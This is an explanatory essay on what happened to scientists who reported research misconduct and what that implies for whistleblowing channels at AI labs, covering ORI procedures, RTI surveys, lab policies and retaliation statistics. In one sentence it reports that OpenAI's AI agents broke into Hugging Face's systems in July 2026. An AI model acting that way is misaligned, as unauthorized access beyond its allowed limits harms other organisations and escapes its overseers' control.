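# What happened to scientists who reported misconduct, and what it implies for reporting channels inside AI labs

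## How misconduct is reported in science and safety concerns in AI labs

A whistleblower is a person who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Since 1989, American scientists have had a federal procedure for reporting colleagues they suspect of inventing results, and researchers have measured some of what happened to the people who used it. AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, began publishing whistleblowing policies much later. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was the first to do so, in October 2024. No lab yet publishes regular figures on what happens to the reports it receives.

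### A misconduct case in US science

The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research. ORI oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the Public Health Service, a group of federal agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. Fabrication is making up data or results. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or data, or leaving results out, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, results or words without giving credit. Honest errors and differences of scientific opinion do not count as misconduct. To find misconduct, an institution must show that the conduct departed significantly from accepted practice in the field and that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The standard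 of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not.

This definition of research misconduct is narrower than most people's idea of bad science. It does not cover a biologist who pastes the wrong image into a figure by mistake, but it probably covers one who deletes inconvenient data points to rescue a result. It also excludes a laboratory head who bullies students, though the university may have other rules against bullying.

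A postdoctoral researcher who suspects that the head of the laboratory altered an image in a federally funded paper can tell a university official or ORI, in writing or in conversation. The case then goes to the university's research integrity officer, who receives misconduct allegations and runs the process. The officer first assesses whether the allegation fits the definition of misconduct, whether the federal rule covers the research, and whether the allegation is credible and specific enough that someone could find evidence for or against it.

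If an allegation qualifies, the university opens an inquiry, a first look at the evidence to decide whether to investigate fully. The university must secure notebooks, hard drives and original images before or when it notifies the accused, since a warning would give a guilty person time to destroy them. Nobody may find the accused guilty at this stage.

If the inquiry suggests that the allegation may have substance, the university opens an investigation. People with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest examine the records and interview the accused, the postdoc and other witnesses. The accused sees a draft report and has 30 days to comment. A senior administrator, whom the federal rule calls the institutional deciding official, then makes the university's decision. ORI reviews the record and can ask for more work, close the case or make a federal finding. After a federal finding,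 the government can require supervision of the scientist's work or bar the scientist from federal funding for a number of years. The accused can contest the finding before an administrative law judge, but the postdoc can't, because the whistleblower is a witness and not a party. Until the file reaches ORI, the institution that employs both people and holds the grant makes every decision.

These steps follow 42 CFR Part 93, which the Department of Health and Human Services revised in September 2024 for the first time since 2005. Institutions have had to apply the new version since 1 January 2026. It sets out the assessment as a separate step, defines "intentionally", "knowingly" and "recklessly", and removes self-plagiarism and authorship disputes from the definition of misconduct. It also bars one person from serving as both research integrity officer and deciding official. Appeals now rest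 mainly on the written record instead of a fresh hearing. Whistleblowers may notice the longer time limits most. Universities now have 90 days for an inquiry, up from 60, and 180 days for an investigation, up from 120. This raises the combined limit from 180 days to 270, and institutions can get extensions.

A misconduct investigation begins only when somebody reports a concern. ORI has no inspectors who visit laboratories, and journal reviewers see the finished manuscript but not the notebook behind it. Outsiders catch some cases, for instance by spotting duplicated images in published papers, but often only a colleague who was present can tell that a plausible measurement was never taken.

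The US Office of Research Integrity commissioned the polling firm Gallup to survey scientists about how much misconduct they see among colleagues and how much of it they report. Gallup contacted 4,298 scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health, and about 2,200 described what they had seen in their own departments over three years. Sandra Titus, James Wells and Lawrence Rhoades published the results in *Nature* in June 2008. They checked the descriptions against the federal definition of misconduct and counted 201 likely incidents, or about 3 per 100 respondents per year. They then assumed that the scientists who had not replied had seen nothing, which lowered the rate to about 1.5 per 100. Applying that rate to roughly 155,000 researchers with federal health funding gave about 2,325 possible cases a year. Only about 58 per cent of them reached university officials, according to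 the Canadian Association of University Teachers.

On those figures, universities would receive reports of about 1,350 possible cases a year, and nearly 1,000 more would go unreported. ORI was receiving about 24 investigation reports a year. The survey estimates count suspicions that no committee had tested, and they are now almost two decades old. Many of the 1,350 would have properly ended at the assessment or inquiry stage, so the gap between 1,350 and 24 does not measure cover-ups. The unreported cases are more troubling, because no one with authority had the chance to look at them. Titus and colleagues suggested that people hesitate to cast suspicion on those they work with, and that institutions hesitate to pass on cases that could damage their reputation, threaten their funding or lead to long and costly investigations. They recommended better protection for whistleblowers, clearer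 reporting procedures, and audits of research records so that detection would not depend on complaints alone.

### What AI labs offer their staff

AI labs have no comparable system. Engineers have no federal definition of a reportable concern, and no office reviews a lab's handling of an internal report as ORI reviews a university's. Much of what worries safety staff also breaks no rule. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law protected people who reported illegal acts but did not help with risks that were not yet illegal. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), one signatory, Daniel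 Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

The public depends on insiders at AI labs for much the same reason as in science. A model can become dangerous long before its release, while only the lab's staff are using it. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a December 2025 article in Transformer, argues that insiders may be the only way to learn whether a lab is keeping to its voluntary safety standards. Outsiders sometimes learn of a problem by being harmed by it. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

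OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after a public dispute over its non-disclosure agreements. In July, insiders had complained that the agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such disclosures. The first version of the policy was three pages long; the revision of 12 January 2026 is thirteen and adds a separate category for AI safety concerns, which need not involve a broken rule. Under the revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), people can report misconduct to a manager, to the compliance, legal or human resources teams, to security investigators, or through the Integrity Line, a reporting service managed by the compliance team. The Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports, and the team can reply without learning who sent them. OpenAI prefers that staff raise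 AI safety concerns in ordinary working discussions, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line if discussion fails or feels uncomfortable. Staff may also go to outside authorities without telling the company first.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in December 2025 by publishing a narrower whistleblowing policy. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for testing and safeguarding models as they grow more capable. Other kinds of misconduct fall under internal policies that Anthropic had not released. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic has since updated the whistleblowing policy,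 most recently in a version dated March 2026.

Google, Meta and xAI had not published a full whistleblowing policy by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, stopped collecting evidence for its latest ratings. Google's public code of conduct bans retaliation. The company told the institute in 2025 that staff can report anonymously to the legal or human resources departments, an outside third party or a public authority. xAI, which makes the Grok models, said staff can report to its legal and human resources departments, managers and public authorities. It allows anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. Meta has a public code of conduct, harassment policy and reporting line, but its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available only to the people it covers. Meta is also drafting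 a procedure for reports of catastrophic risk and of breaches of its AI safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that those reports would all ultimately go to Meta's internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk.

Part of the pressure to publish has come from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. In July 2025 it launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with more than 35 signatories, including former lab employees and legal scholars. *AI Companies*, the campaign's open call, sets out a scale of disclosure. A company at Level 0 discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the number of retaliation complaints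 and how many whistleblowers later left. AIWI argues that a procedure contains no trade secrets and that many insiders do not know or trust the channels they have. It supports the second claim with interviews and an anonymous survey, which can show that the problem exists but not how common it is. One respondent wrote of the company's procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". If staff are afraid to ask for the policy, publishing it would let them read it without asking, as well as opening it to outside scrutiny.

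The campaign has had a mixed reception. Transformer reported that one AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch would not name, answered with a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI discussed AIWI's criticisms with the group, but said it was already revising its policy when it received them. AIWI judged in a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), that the new text wholly or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. No major lab has reached Level 2. Publishing results is not unusual elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

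### How good the policies are on paper

The Future of Life Institute has scored the policies twice in the past year or so, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Lab | Whistleblowing policy public? | Score, November 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since December 2025, for breaches of its safety framework | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Not in full | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024, revised January 2026 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
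| Meta | Not in full | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each score is the average of five groups of items, 29 items in all, covering reporting channels, protection of whistleblowers, investigations, how the system is run and provisions specific to AI. One item is whether investigators and an anonymous reporter can exchange messages, and another is whether the reporter hears back within three months. The institute took most of the 29 items from an international standard for whistleblowing systems, the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It gives zero wherever it finds no information. Because it counts companies' answers to a private questionnaire as well as their published documents, Google could lead in November 2025 without a full public policy. Meta didn't answer the questionnaire for that edition but did for the next, so some of its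 rise probably reflects what it told the institute rather than any change it made.

The differences among the top three are too small to rank them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy provides for it and the institute had given OpenAI ten the previous November. Restoring the ten would raise OpenAI's average by a quarter of a point, most of its gap to first place.

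The items on which every lab scored zero are more informative. No company received any credit for watching for retaliation for a year after a case closes, or for measuring how well its system works. The scores are also a poor guide to conduct, which the institute rates separately. It called Meta's policy scores reasonable but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir and faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

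OpenAI's staff have had a published policy for longer than staff at any other lab, but the events of autumn 2026 show how much a policy can leave unresolved. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the company ignored emails from employees warning that it was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Soon afterwards OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three deny this and say they believe they dealt with outside parties only as their jobs required. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that the company had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch, who runs AIWI and is not a neutral observer, treats the firings as proof that self-policing fails. The public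 record does not settle who is right, and a longer policy would not have settled it either. Designers of reporting channels would benefit from knowing which features change what happens to the whistleblower and which change what happens to the reported problem.

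## Retaliation and career damage: what surveys of scientists found

Retaliation is harm done to a person because they reported, or to deter them or others from reporting. An adverse outcome is any harm that follows a report, whether or not anyone intended it. Whistleblowers can usually say they lost a job or a grant, but can rarely prove why, so surveys of scientists mostly measure adverse outcomes. A company that promises not to retaliate promises to prevent only some of these outcomes.

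Reporting misconduct can damage a career even when no one retaliates. De Peuter and Storms (2021), in *Whistleblowing in Science*, describe a laboratory at the University of Wisconsin that closed because its head had falsified data. The graduate students could continue elsewhere, but for most of them that meant almost starting over. Three abandoned research on which they had spent a combined 16 years. A student who reports a supervisor can lose a doctorate this way. A ban on retaliation would not help that student, but a new supervisor and another year of funding might.

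A report can also expose the whistleblower's own misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report 1995* (1996) summarises the case of a former postdoctoral researcher who accused a scientist of fabricating data in three papers and a grant application. A university committee found fabricated data in one publication and concluded that the postdoc was responsible for it. Punishing the postdoc for the fabrication would not be retaliation, even if nobody would have found it without the report. But a university that wanted to retaliate could make the same accusation falsely, and only someone who examines the evidence can tell the difference.

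### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI defines retaliation as adverse action taken because someone used their rights under its policy, or intended to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith. Its examples include attempted dismissal and demotion, as well as "a pattern of intentionally isolating you". It excludes "honest feedback or performance management".

If an engineer reports that a team skipped a safety test and the manager tells colleagues to keep the engineer out of project discussions, that is retaliation under OpenAI's definition. The definition does not apply if colleagues individually stop inviting the engineer to lunch because they feel awkward, since nobody has isolated the engineer on purpose. The engineer may still be just as lonely and just as likely to leave. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency that hears civil servants' employment appeals,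 drew a similar line when it surveyed federal employees, counting unhappy co-workers as a "negative experience" that fell short of reprisal.

The exclusion for performance management is harder to apply. Suppose the engineer gets a poor rating at the next review and the manager cites missed deadlines. If anyone with that record would have received the same rating, it is ordinary management. If the rating would have been better without the report, it is both adverse action taken because of a report and performance management, which OpenAI excludes. The company may have meant "honest" to cover both feedback and performance management, but the wording is unclear. It could clarify this by excluding only decisions it would have made without the report. It would still need a rule for mixed motives, because a manager can resent a report and also be right about the deadlines.

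An investigator would want to know whether the manager knew about the report, how the engineer was rated earlier, and how the manager rated others who missed similar deadlines. Motive is also the central question in the dispute over the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026.

Measures meant to protect a whistleblower can also harm them. A lab might move the engineer to another team to keep them away from the person they reported, and the engineer might then lose interesting work because they made a report. The lab would avoid most of these cases by asking the whistleblower first and, where possible, moving the accused instead.

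### What happened to 68 whistleblowers

In 1993 the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) commissioned the Research Triangle Institute (RTI), a research organisation in North Carolina, to find out what happened to whistleblowers in closed misconduct cases. RTI finished the study in 1995 with answers from 68 of them. According to ORI, 69 per cent reported at least one negative outcome. A quarter, or about 17 people, reported serious harm, such as losing their position or being denied tenure, a promotion or a pay rise.

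The lesser harms included cuts to research or travel money, counter-allegations, ostracism, and delays in the handling of manuscripts and grant applications. Whistleblowers suffered them both while the institution was dealing with the allegation and afterward. Negative consequences followed whether or not the institution substantiated the allegation. Whistleblowers blamed the accused, colleagues, professional societies and institutional officials. They most often held officials responsible for the worst harm, partly because officials have powers that colleagues lack, such as ending a contract.

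De Peuter and Storms report that between 15 and 43 per cent of whistleblowers came under some kind of pressure to drop the allegation, a range they take from two earlier papers. They also report, again second-hand, that 12 per cent resigned and 9 per cent did not have their posts renewed or failed to get tenure.

Yet most of the 68 did not think reporting had done them lasting damage. About 62 per cent rated its effect on their careers, professional activities and personal lives as neutral, 28 per cent as negative and 10 per cent as mixed. Those who saw damage to their careers most often mentioned reputation, promotions, income, job mobility and collaborations. In their personal lives, they mentioned mental and physical health, money and the effect on a spouse. One in four said reporting had been good for their self-esteem.

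RTI also asked the whistleblowers whether they would report again. Sixty-eight per cent said they would, 12 per cent said they probably would, 10 per cent were uncertain and 10 per cent said they would not. Even among those who had suffered severe consequences, more than half said they would. These answers are encouraging, but they come from people who had already chosen to report once and had seen a case through to its end. Such people may be unusually determined, so their answers are a poor guide to how a hesitant colleague would react to the same risks.

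Two quite different summaries of the survey are both fair to the data. ORI stressed that most whistleblowers reported a neutral effect. De Peuter and Storms, relying partly on the same data, call the prevalence of repercussions "staggering" and argue that a duty to report misconduct would currently do more harm than good. Some of the negative outcomes, such as a delayed manuscript or coldness from colleagues, are ones a career can survive. But a scientist who used the survey to estimate their own risk would see roughly a one-in-four chance of serious loss, and might reasonably decide not to report even though the most likely result is little lasting damage.

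The share of whistleblowers counted as seriously harmed also depends on the definition used. The Online Ethics Center's *Topics*, a teaching guide, puts the share in the RTI survey at about 10 per cent, giving dismissal and loss of support as examples of significant harm. ORI's figure of 25 per cent also includes people who missed a promotion or a pay rise. An AI lab that published a figure for "serious retaliation" could more than halve it by choosing the narrower definition, so it would need to publish the definition too.

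### Publicity and lawyers

In *The fallout*, Lubalin and Matheson (1999), two of RTI's researchers, compared the whistleblowers with scientists who had been accused and exonerated. A substantial minority of each group suffered no adverse outcome during the case, contrary to the impression that notorious cases create. In the longer run, most people in each group saw little effect on their careers, though those who did see an effect generally called it negative. Whistleblowers reported more harm during the case, and more severe harm, than the exonerated scientists did, but the exonerated scientists fared worse in health and self-esteem.

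Lubalin and Matheson also advised warning people on both sides about the harm they were likely to suffer if their case became notorious or if they hired a lawyer. In RTI's survey of people exonerated of misconduct, also carried out for the Office of Research Integrity, 93 per cent of those whose cases received publicity reported negative consequences, against 47 per cent of the rest. Of those who used a lawyer, 89 per cent reported negative consequences and 38 per cent reported severe ones, against 41 per cent and 3 per cent of those who did not.

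RTI thought the most plausible explanation was that people who expected the worst were the most likely to hire a lawyer, so we shouldn't conclude that lawyers get people fired. Something similar may be true of publicity, since a person who has already lost a job has less to lose by talking to a reporter. The numbers are also small, since only about a quarter of the exonerated said their cases had received publicity. Lubalin and Matheson advised institutions to act promptly and limit access to information about the case. An AI lab could follow that advice without discouraging anyone from seeking legal help.

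Notorious cases still matter because they are the ones other scientists hear about. In the 1990s, Hoke's *Veteran Whistleblowers Advise Other Would-Be 'Ethical Resisters' To Carefully Weigh Personal Consequences* reported on Carolyn Phinney, who won $1.246 million in court but suffered post-traumatic stress disorder and was unemployed. A colleague who read about Phinney would learn that whistleblowers could lose their careers even if they won in court, but would not hear about those to whom nothing happened, because they had no story to tell a journalist.

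### Why other surveys give other answers

In a survey published in *Nature* in 2010, Gerald Koocher and Patricia Keith-Spiegel studied how scientists deal with colleagues' questionable conduct. Scientists often do this through a private conversation instead of a formal complaint. Most respondents said they would act again, and sooner. In *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct* (2020), Horbach, Breit and colleagues surveyed researchers at eight European universities and studied the role of power relations.

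Surveys outside science are useful comparisons because researchers found their whistleblowers in different ways. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) uses answers from federal employees whose organisations had identified them as the source of a report. *Blowing The Whistle*, a later study of the federal workforce, does the same for 1992 and 2010. An interview in the India Environment Portal's *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* gives results from a study of 394 whistleblowers, whom researchers found through a support line.

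| Who answered | No harm | Worst harm reported |
|---|---|---|
| 68 whistleblowers in closed ORI cases, 1995 | 31% | 25% lost a post or missed tenure, a promotion or a pay rise |
| Scientists in Koocher and Keith-Spiegel's survey, 2010 | 40% | No comparable figure |
| Federal employees known to have reported, 1980 | 55% | About 20% experienced reprisal or a threat of it |
| Federal employees known to have reported, 1992 and 2010 | No comparable figure | About one-third perceived reprisal, threats or both |
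| 394 whistleblowers found through a support line | No comparable figure | 69% of those who reported internally lost their jobs or had to resign or retire |

The RTI survey and the support-line study both found a rate of 69 per cent, but the RTI figure counts any negative outcome, even a delayed manuscript, while the support-line figure counts only people whose jobs ended. People usually call a support line because something has gone wrong, so a sample of callers overrepresents bad outcomes. The federal surveys probably understate the harm, because they are sent only to current employees and miss anyone an agency has already dismissed.

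No figure in the table is therefore a general rate of harm to whistleblowers. The federal surveys come closest to covering ordinary reports, and more than half of the identified whistleblowers in 1980 said nothing had happened to them. About 11 per cent said management had given them credit. The RTI survey covers formal accusations of fraud, where the stakes are higher for everyone. An AI lab's channel will receive both kinds of report, from a complaint that a test was rushed to an allegation that an executive misled a regulator, so a single average would mean little.

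### What the 1995 figures leave out

The survey of exonerated scientists used a questionnaire modelled on the one for whistleblowers, and RTI warned that the answers were beliefs and perceptions, not established facts. Some people said they had no lawyer but then reported legal fees, and six people on ORI's list of accused scientists said they had never been involved with an allegation. Whistleblowers can overestimate or underestimate the retaliation they faced. They may blame their report when reviewers who had never heard of it reject a grant application, or they may never find out that a former supervisor gave a damning reference over the telephone.

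ORI's summary of the whistleblower survey does not give a response rate. For the survey of the exonerated, RTI started with 105 names, found apparently current addresses for 86 living people and received 51 completed questionnaires. The response rate was 64 per cent after excluding six people who denied any involvement, but the 51 were slightly under half of the original list. Those who answered resembled the full list in their recorded characteristics, but RTI could not check whether they had suffered as badly. People who have left science in disgust are hard to trace and unlikely to complete a questionnaire.

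Restricting the survey to closed cases in ORI's files excluded more people. Institutions did not have to tell ORI about an inquiry that found no reason for an investigation, unless ORI asked. A postdoc who gave in to pressure and withdrew an allegation early might therefore never appear in the files, which would make the survey understate harm. On the other hand, cases that reach a federal office are likely to be more bitter than those a department settles informally, which would make the survey overstate harm for reports in general. RTI judged that ORI's closed cases did not represent any larger set, so it ran no significance tests on the survey of the exonerated.

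The survey's most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group, since scientists also lose grants, promotions and jobs without reporting anyone. About 17 of the 68 whistleblowers suffered serious harm. If 10 per cent of similar scientists would have suffered the same setbacks over the same years anyway, reporting would account for about ten of the 17 cases. If the normal rate were 20 per cent, it would account for only three or four. Either rate is conceivable for junior scientists on short contracts, and we can't tell from the survey which is closer.

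### The repeat study that failed

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) planned to try again. In *Evaluating the Impact on Whistleblowers Who Report Research Misconduct*, it announced that it would interview whistleblowers in closed cases about what had happened to them before, during and after the investigation. It expected to have the results in 2009.

The interviews never took place. Greene, Bonito and colleagues (2011) explain in *Whistleblowers in Research Misconduct Cases* that RTI had planned to build on the first survey, in which it wrote to whistleblowers directly. But by then officials were interpreting the federal rules on whistleblowers' confidentiality strictly, so ORI could not give RTI a list of names. RTI developed and tested several other ways to compile one, but none worked, so it redesigned the study.

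RTI instead interviewed research integrity officers at 102 of 141 universities and colleges, a response rate of 72 per cent, and asked them what whistleblowers had wanted to know at each stage of a case. The answers were useful for training officers but could not replace the missing interviews, because an integrity officer has no way of knowing that a former postdoc has failed to find work at another university three years later. The officers were also senior members of their institutions, and more than a third also held the title of vice president. Whistleblowers in the first survey had most often blamed institutional officials for the worst harm.

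The first study had missed people who considered reporting but decided against it. In the new study, 11 officers had spoken to such a person but had never dealt with an actual whistleblower. Six of the 11 described that person as junior, compared with about a quarter of the officers who described an actual whistleblower.

AI labs can avoid ORI's problem fairly easily. It arose because nobody asked the whistleblowers, when they reported, whether a researcher could contact them later. A lab could ask this of everyone who uses its channel and give an outside research group the names of those who agree. People who report anonymously could agree to receive a questionnaire through the reporting tool, if the tool lets them keep reading messages after the case closes.

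The Merit Systems Protection Board's surveys suggest another solution. The board asked federal employees whether they had reported wrongdoing, so it did not need a list of whistleblowers. By 1984 it could compare answers from different years. An outside group could send a similar questionnaire to staff at several AI labs. The survey would have to include people who had recently left, or it would miss everyone a lab had pushed out.

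### How many reports it takes to detect retaliation

Even with perfect access to the data, a single lab would struggle to learn whether its whistleblowers come to harm. Suppose that 15 per cent of staff leave within two years, and that reporting a concern doubles this to 30 per cent. These rates are invented, but any lab should want to know about a doubling. The lab compares its whistleblowers with an equal number of colleagues who did not report, matched on team, seniority, length of service and past ratings. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling.

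The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two departure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent chance of detection. With rates of 0.15 and 0.30, the part in square brackets is 0.3375 and the squared difference is 0.0225. Dividing the first by the second gives 15, and multiplying by 7.84, the square of 1.96 + 0.84, gives about 118. A slightly more exact formula gives 121, so the lab needs about 120 whistleblowers and 120 matched colleagues.

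A lab that receives 20 reports a year, each from a different person, would need six years to reach about 120 whistleblowers, and two more to see whether the last of them left. By then the lab would probably have different managers and a different policy, so the findings would describe the lab as it used to be.

One year's reports would not help the lab much. It would expect six of its 20 whistleblowers to leave, against three of the 20 colleagues, and a gap that small often arises by chance. The lab would detect a real doubling only about one time in five. With 20 people in each group, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the departure rate were about 55 per cent among whistleblowers, against 15 per cent among colleagues. A lab could therefore truthfully announce that it had found no significant difference while its whistleblowers were leaving at twice the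 normal rate. When RTI surveyed the exonerated, the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal surveys, would not allow it to analyse any group with fewer than 30 completed questionnaires. In a normal year, a single lab would have too few whistleblowers to meet that minimum.

The lab has plenty of staff who have not reported anything, and comparing each whistleblower with more of them helps a little. With four colleagues per whistleblower, the lab would need about 85 whistleblowers. Even with an unlimited number, it would need more than 70, which is still over three years of reports.

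Pooling helps far more. Six labs with 20 reports each would have 120 whistleblowers after a single year, and an answer two years later. But an average can hide one bad lab among five good ones. If 60 per cent of whistleblowers left one lab and the normal 15 per cent left the others, the pooled rate would be 22.5 per cent, and the pooled comparison would detect the problem only about one time in three. The bad lab's own figures would probably show the problem, because an effect that large is visible even among 20 people. The group analysing the data should therefore check each lab separately for extreme results and the pooled data for moderate ones.

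A higher departure rate would not prove retaliation. People who report a safety concern may leave because the lab's answer disappointed them, and people who already plan to leave may feel freer to report. The support-line study suggests a way to narrow down the cause, since it also covered 218 people who had observed wrongdoing and stayed silent. Staff who saw a problem and kept quiet are a better comparison than staff who saw nothing because, like the whistleblowers, they have had reason to lose faith in their employer. A lab would still have to investigate individual cases to find out why someone left.

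### How long to keep watching

Under OpenAI's policy for misconduct reports, the company "may" contact people who raised certain concerns, including retaliation, discrimination and harassment, 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether they need support or have suffered retaliation. The separate procedure for AI safety concerns, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation, includes no such check, though someone who warns that a model is unsafe can still complain of retaliation.

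A 45-day check is long enough to notice that a manager has started shouting, but too short to detect most of the serious harm in the RTI survey, such as a missed promotion or pay rise. Many employers make those decisions once a year, so a manager can wait until the check has ended to retaliate. RTI's survey of the exonerated also suggests that severe harm can come late. Lesser harms such as pressure and delays mostly began while the case was open, but depending on the type of severe harm, between a quarter and all of the reported instances came only after the case had closed. These shares are based on only nine people who reported severe harm.

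A lab should therefore follow whistleblowers through at least one full round of pay and promotion decisions after the case closes. Two years would usually cover two rounds. Personnel records already contain much of the information needed, including ratings, pay, promotions, transfers and departures for both whistleblowers and their colleagues. Using these records would avoid the problem of people not answering questionnaires, but it would miss ostracism and effects on health, so the lab would still need to ask people about those.

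Formal complaints of retaliation are easier to count, and AIWI's disclosure scale includes such a count, but they are a weak measure of harm. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) closed nine retaliation complaints in 1995. ORI's *Handling Misconduct* includes guidelines issued that year, which let a university have its own panel investigate a complaint or offer arbitration. If the university chose a panel and substantially followed the guidelines, ORI would not review the merits of the university's decision. A whistleblower who had already suffered for one accusation might well hesitate to bring another to the same employer. A low number of complaints could mean that retaliation is rare or that people have given up complaining.

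In its scale, AIWI also asks labs to publish how many whistleblowers later left. That figure would be much more useful beside the departure rate for matched colleagues, since six departures out of 20 could be alarming at one lab and normal at another. Until labs publish such figures, staff have to judge the risk from other sources, and AIWI advises those considering raising a concern to look at court filings, press coverage, employee reviews and colleagues' experiences. Court filings and press coverage mostly record the cases that went badly, so a lab that treats its whistleblowers well has its own reason to take part in a pooled study.

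## Dependence on the people and institutions reported

Whistleblowers often depend on the accused, or on the institution that employs them both, for things they need and can't easily get elsewhere. A graduate student's supervisor may hold the grant that pays the student's salary, co-author all the student's papers and write the student's most important reference. A foreign student's visa may also depend on the supervisor. A supervisor can withhold all this support out of revenge, and can no longer provide it after losing their job for misconduct. Few employers would trust a reference from someone found to have faked data. The student may therefore end up worse off if the university upholds the allegation than if it dismisses it.

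Authorship is especially hard to replace. De Peuter and Storms describe David Marx, a research assistant who lost all three of his publications after his Harvard supervisor, Karen Ruggiero, was exposed for fraud. Marx later worked under the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who had also manipulated data, and lost seven more papers through no fault of his own. He had not reported anyone, but a whistleblower in his position would have lost the same papers. At Washington State University, a postdoc whose complaint about a colleague's data proved correct still had to leave the laboratory after four years, according to Retraction Watch's *How a researcher faked data and gaslit a labmate for years* (2022). The colleague's misconduct had kept two manuscripts from publication, and the university acted only after the postdoc gave up authorship to make it act.

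### The Wisconsin students

Science's *Truth and Consequences* (2006) follows the six graduate students of Elizabeth Goodwin, the geneticist who headed the Wisconsin laboratory that closed. In October 2005 Goodwin gave one of them, Chantal Ly, three pages of a grant application that might suggest a new project. Ly noticed that a figure labelled unpublished had already appeared in a 2004 paper. Garett Padilla, whose project the application built on, found that it described an experiment he had never done.

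Padilla confronted Goodwin twice. By his account, she first blamed a mix-up of computer files, then asked for forgiveness and offered to tell the National Institutes of Health about some of the problems. He was content to leave it there, but another student, Mary Allen, was not. The six students agreed that they would tell the university only if all of them wanted to, because those furthest into their doctorates had the most to lose. Ly was in her seventh year, and Sarah LaMartina had spent six years on hers. The rule protected these students, but it also let any one of the six block a report. Ly and Padilla went to the head of department on 21 December, about seven weeks after Padilla first confronted Goodwin.

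The university followed its procedures. In January a dean, Irwin Goldman, told the students that their salaries would continue. The university then cancelled three of Goodwin's grants, and the laboratory went two weeks without funding before Goldman found money elsewhere. Goodwin resigned in February, maintaining her innocence, and in May the university reported evidence of deliberate falsification in three grant applications. The students said some professors had taken Goodwin's side before the facts were known, but nobody dismissed the students or stopped their pay.

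Most of the harm to the students came from an ordinary academic judgement. Faculty told Ly, LaMartina and a third student, Jacque Baca, that much of their work from the laboratory was unusable and that they should start new projects. Only one of the six students could continue with her original project. Baca started over at Wisconsin and Allen at the University of Colorado, while Ly, LaMartina and Padilla gave up their doctorates. Goldman called it "horrible" that so many had to start again, but he would not lower the standard for a PhD.

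Some of that loss had other causes. Ly was on her third failing project and had told Goodwin she was worried about her progress before she saw the application. Padilla was already considering law school. The students thought Goodwin's relentless optimism had kept them working on doubtful results, so some of the 16 years those three had spent were wasted before anyone suspected fraud. Reporting exposed the waste and removed a supervisor who might have let them graduate anyway.

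The federal misconduct finding came four years and eight months after the students spoke up, too late to help them (Department of Health and Human Services, *Findings of Scientific Misconduct*, 2010). In the meantime, Allen had to repeat most of a doctorate. Allen's CV dates the Colorado PhD to 2006–2010 and lists a current research professorship there and a post coordinating training in responsible research. Grens reported in *Questioned findings confirmed* that Goodwin's collaborators and the journals' editors now believed that three papers the university had questioned were sound.

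Goldman planned a formal policy to protect future student whistleblowers from retribution and keep their funding secure. Such a policy would have spared the Wisconsin students two anxious weeks. But most of them needed new results, and the policy would have had to guarantee their funding for years while they produced them.

### Who reports and who stays silent

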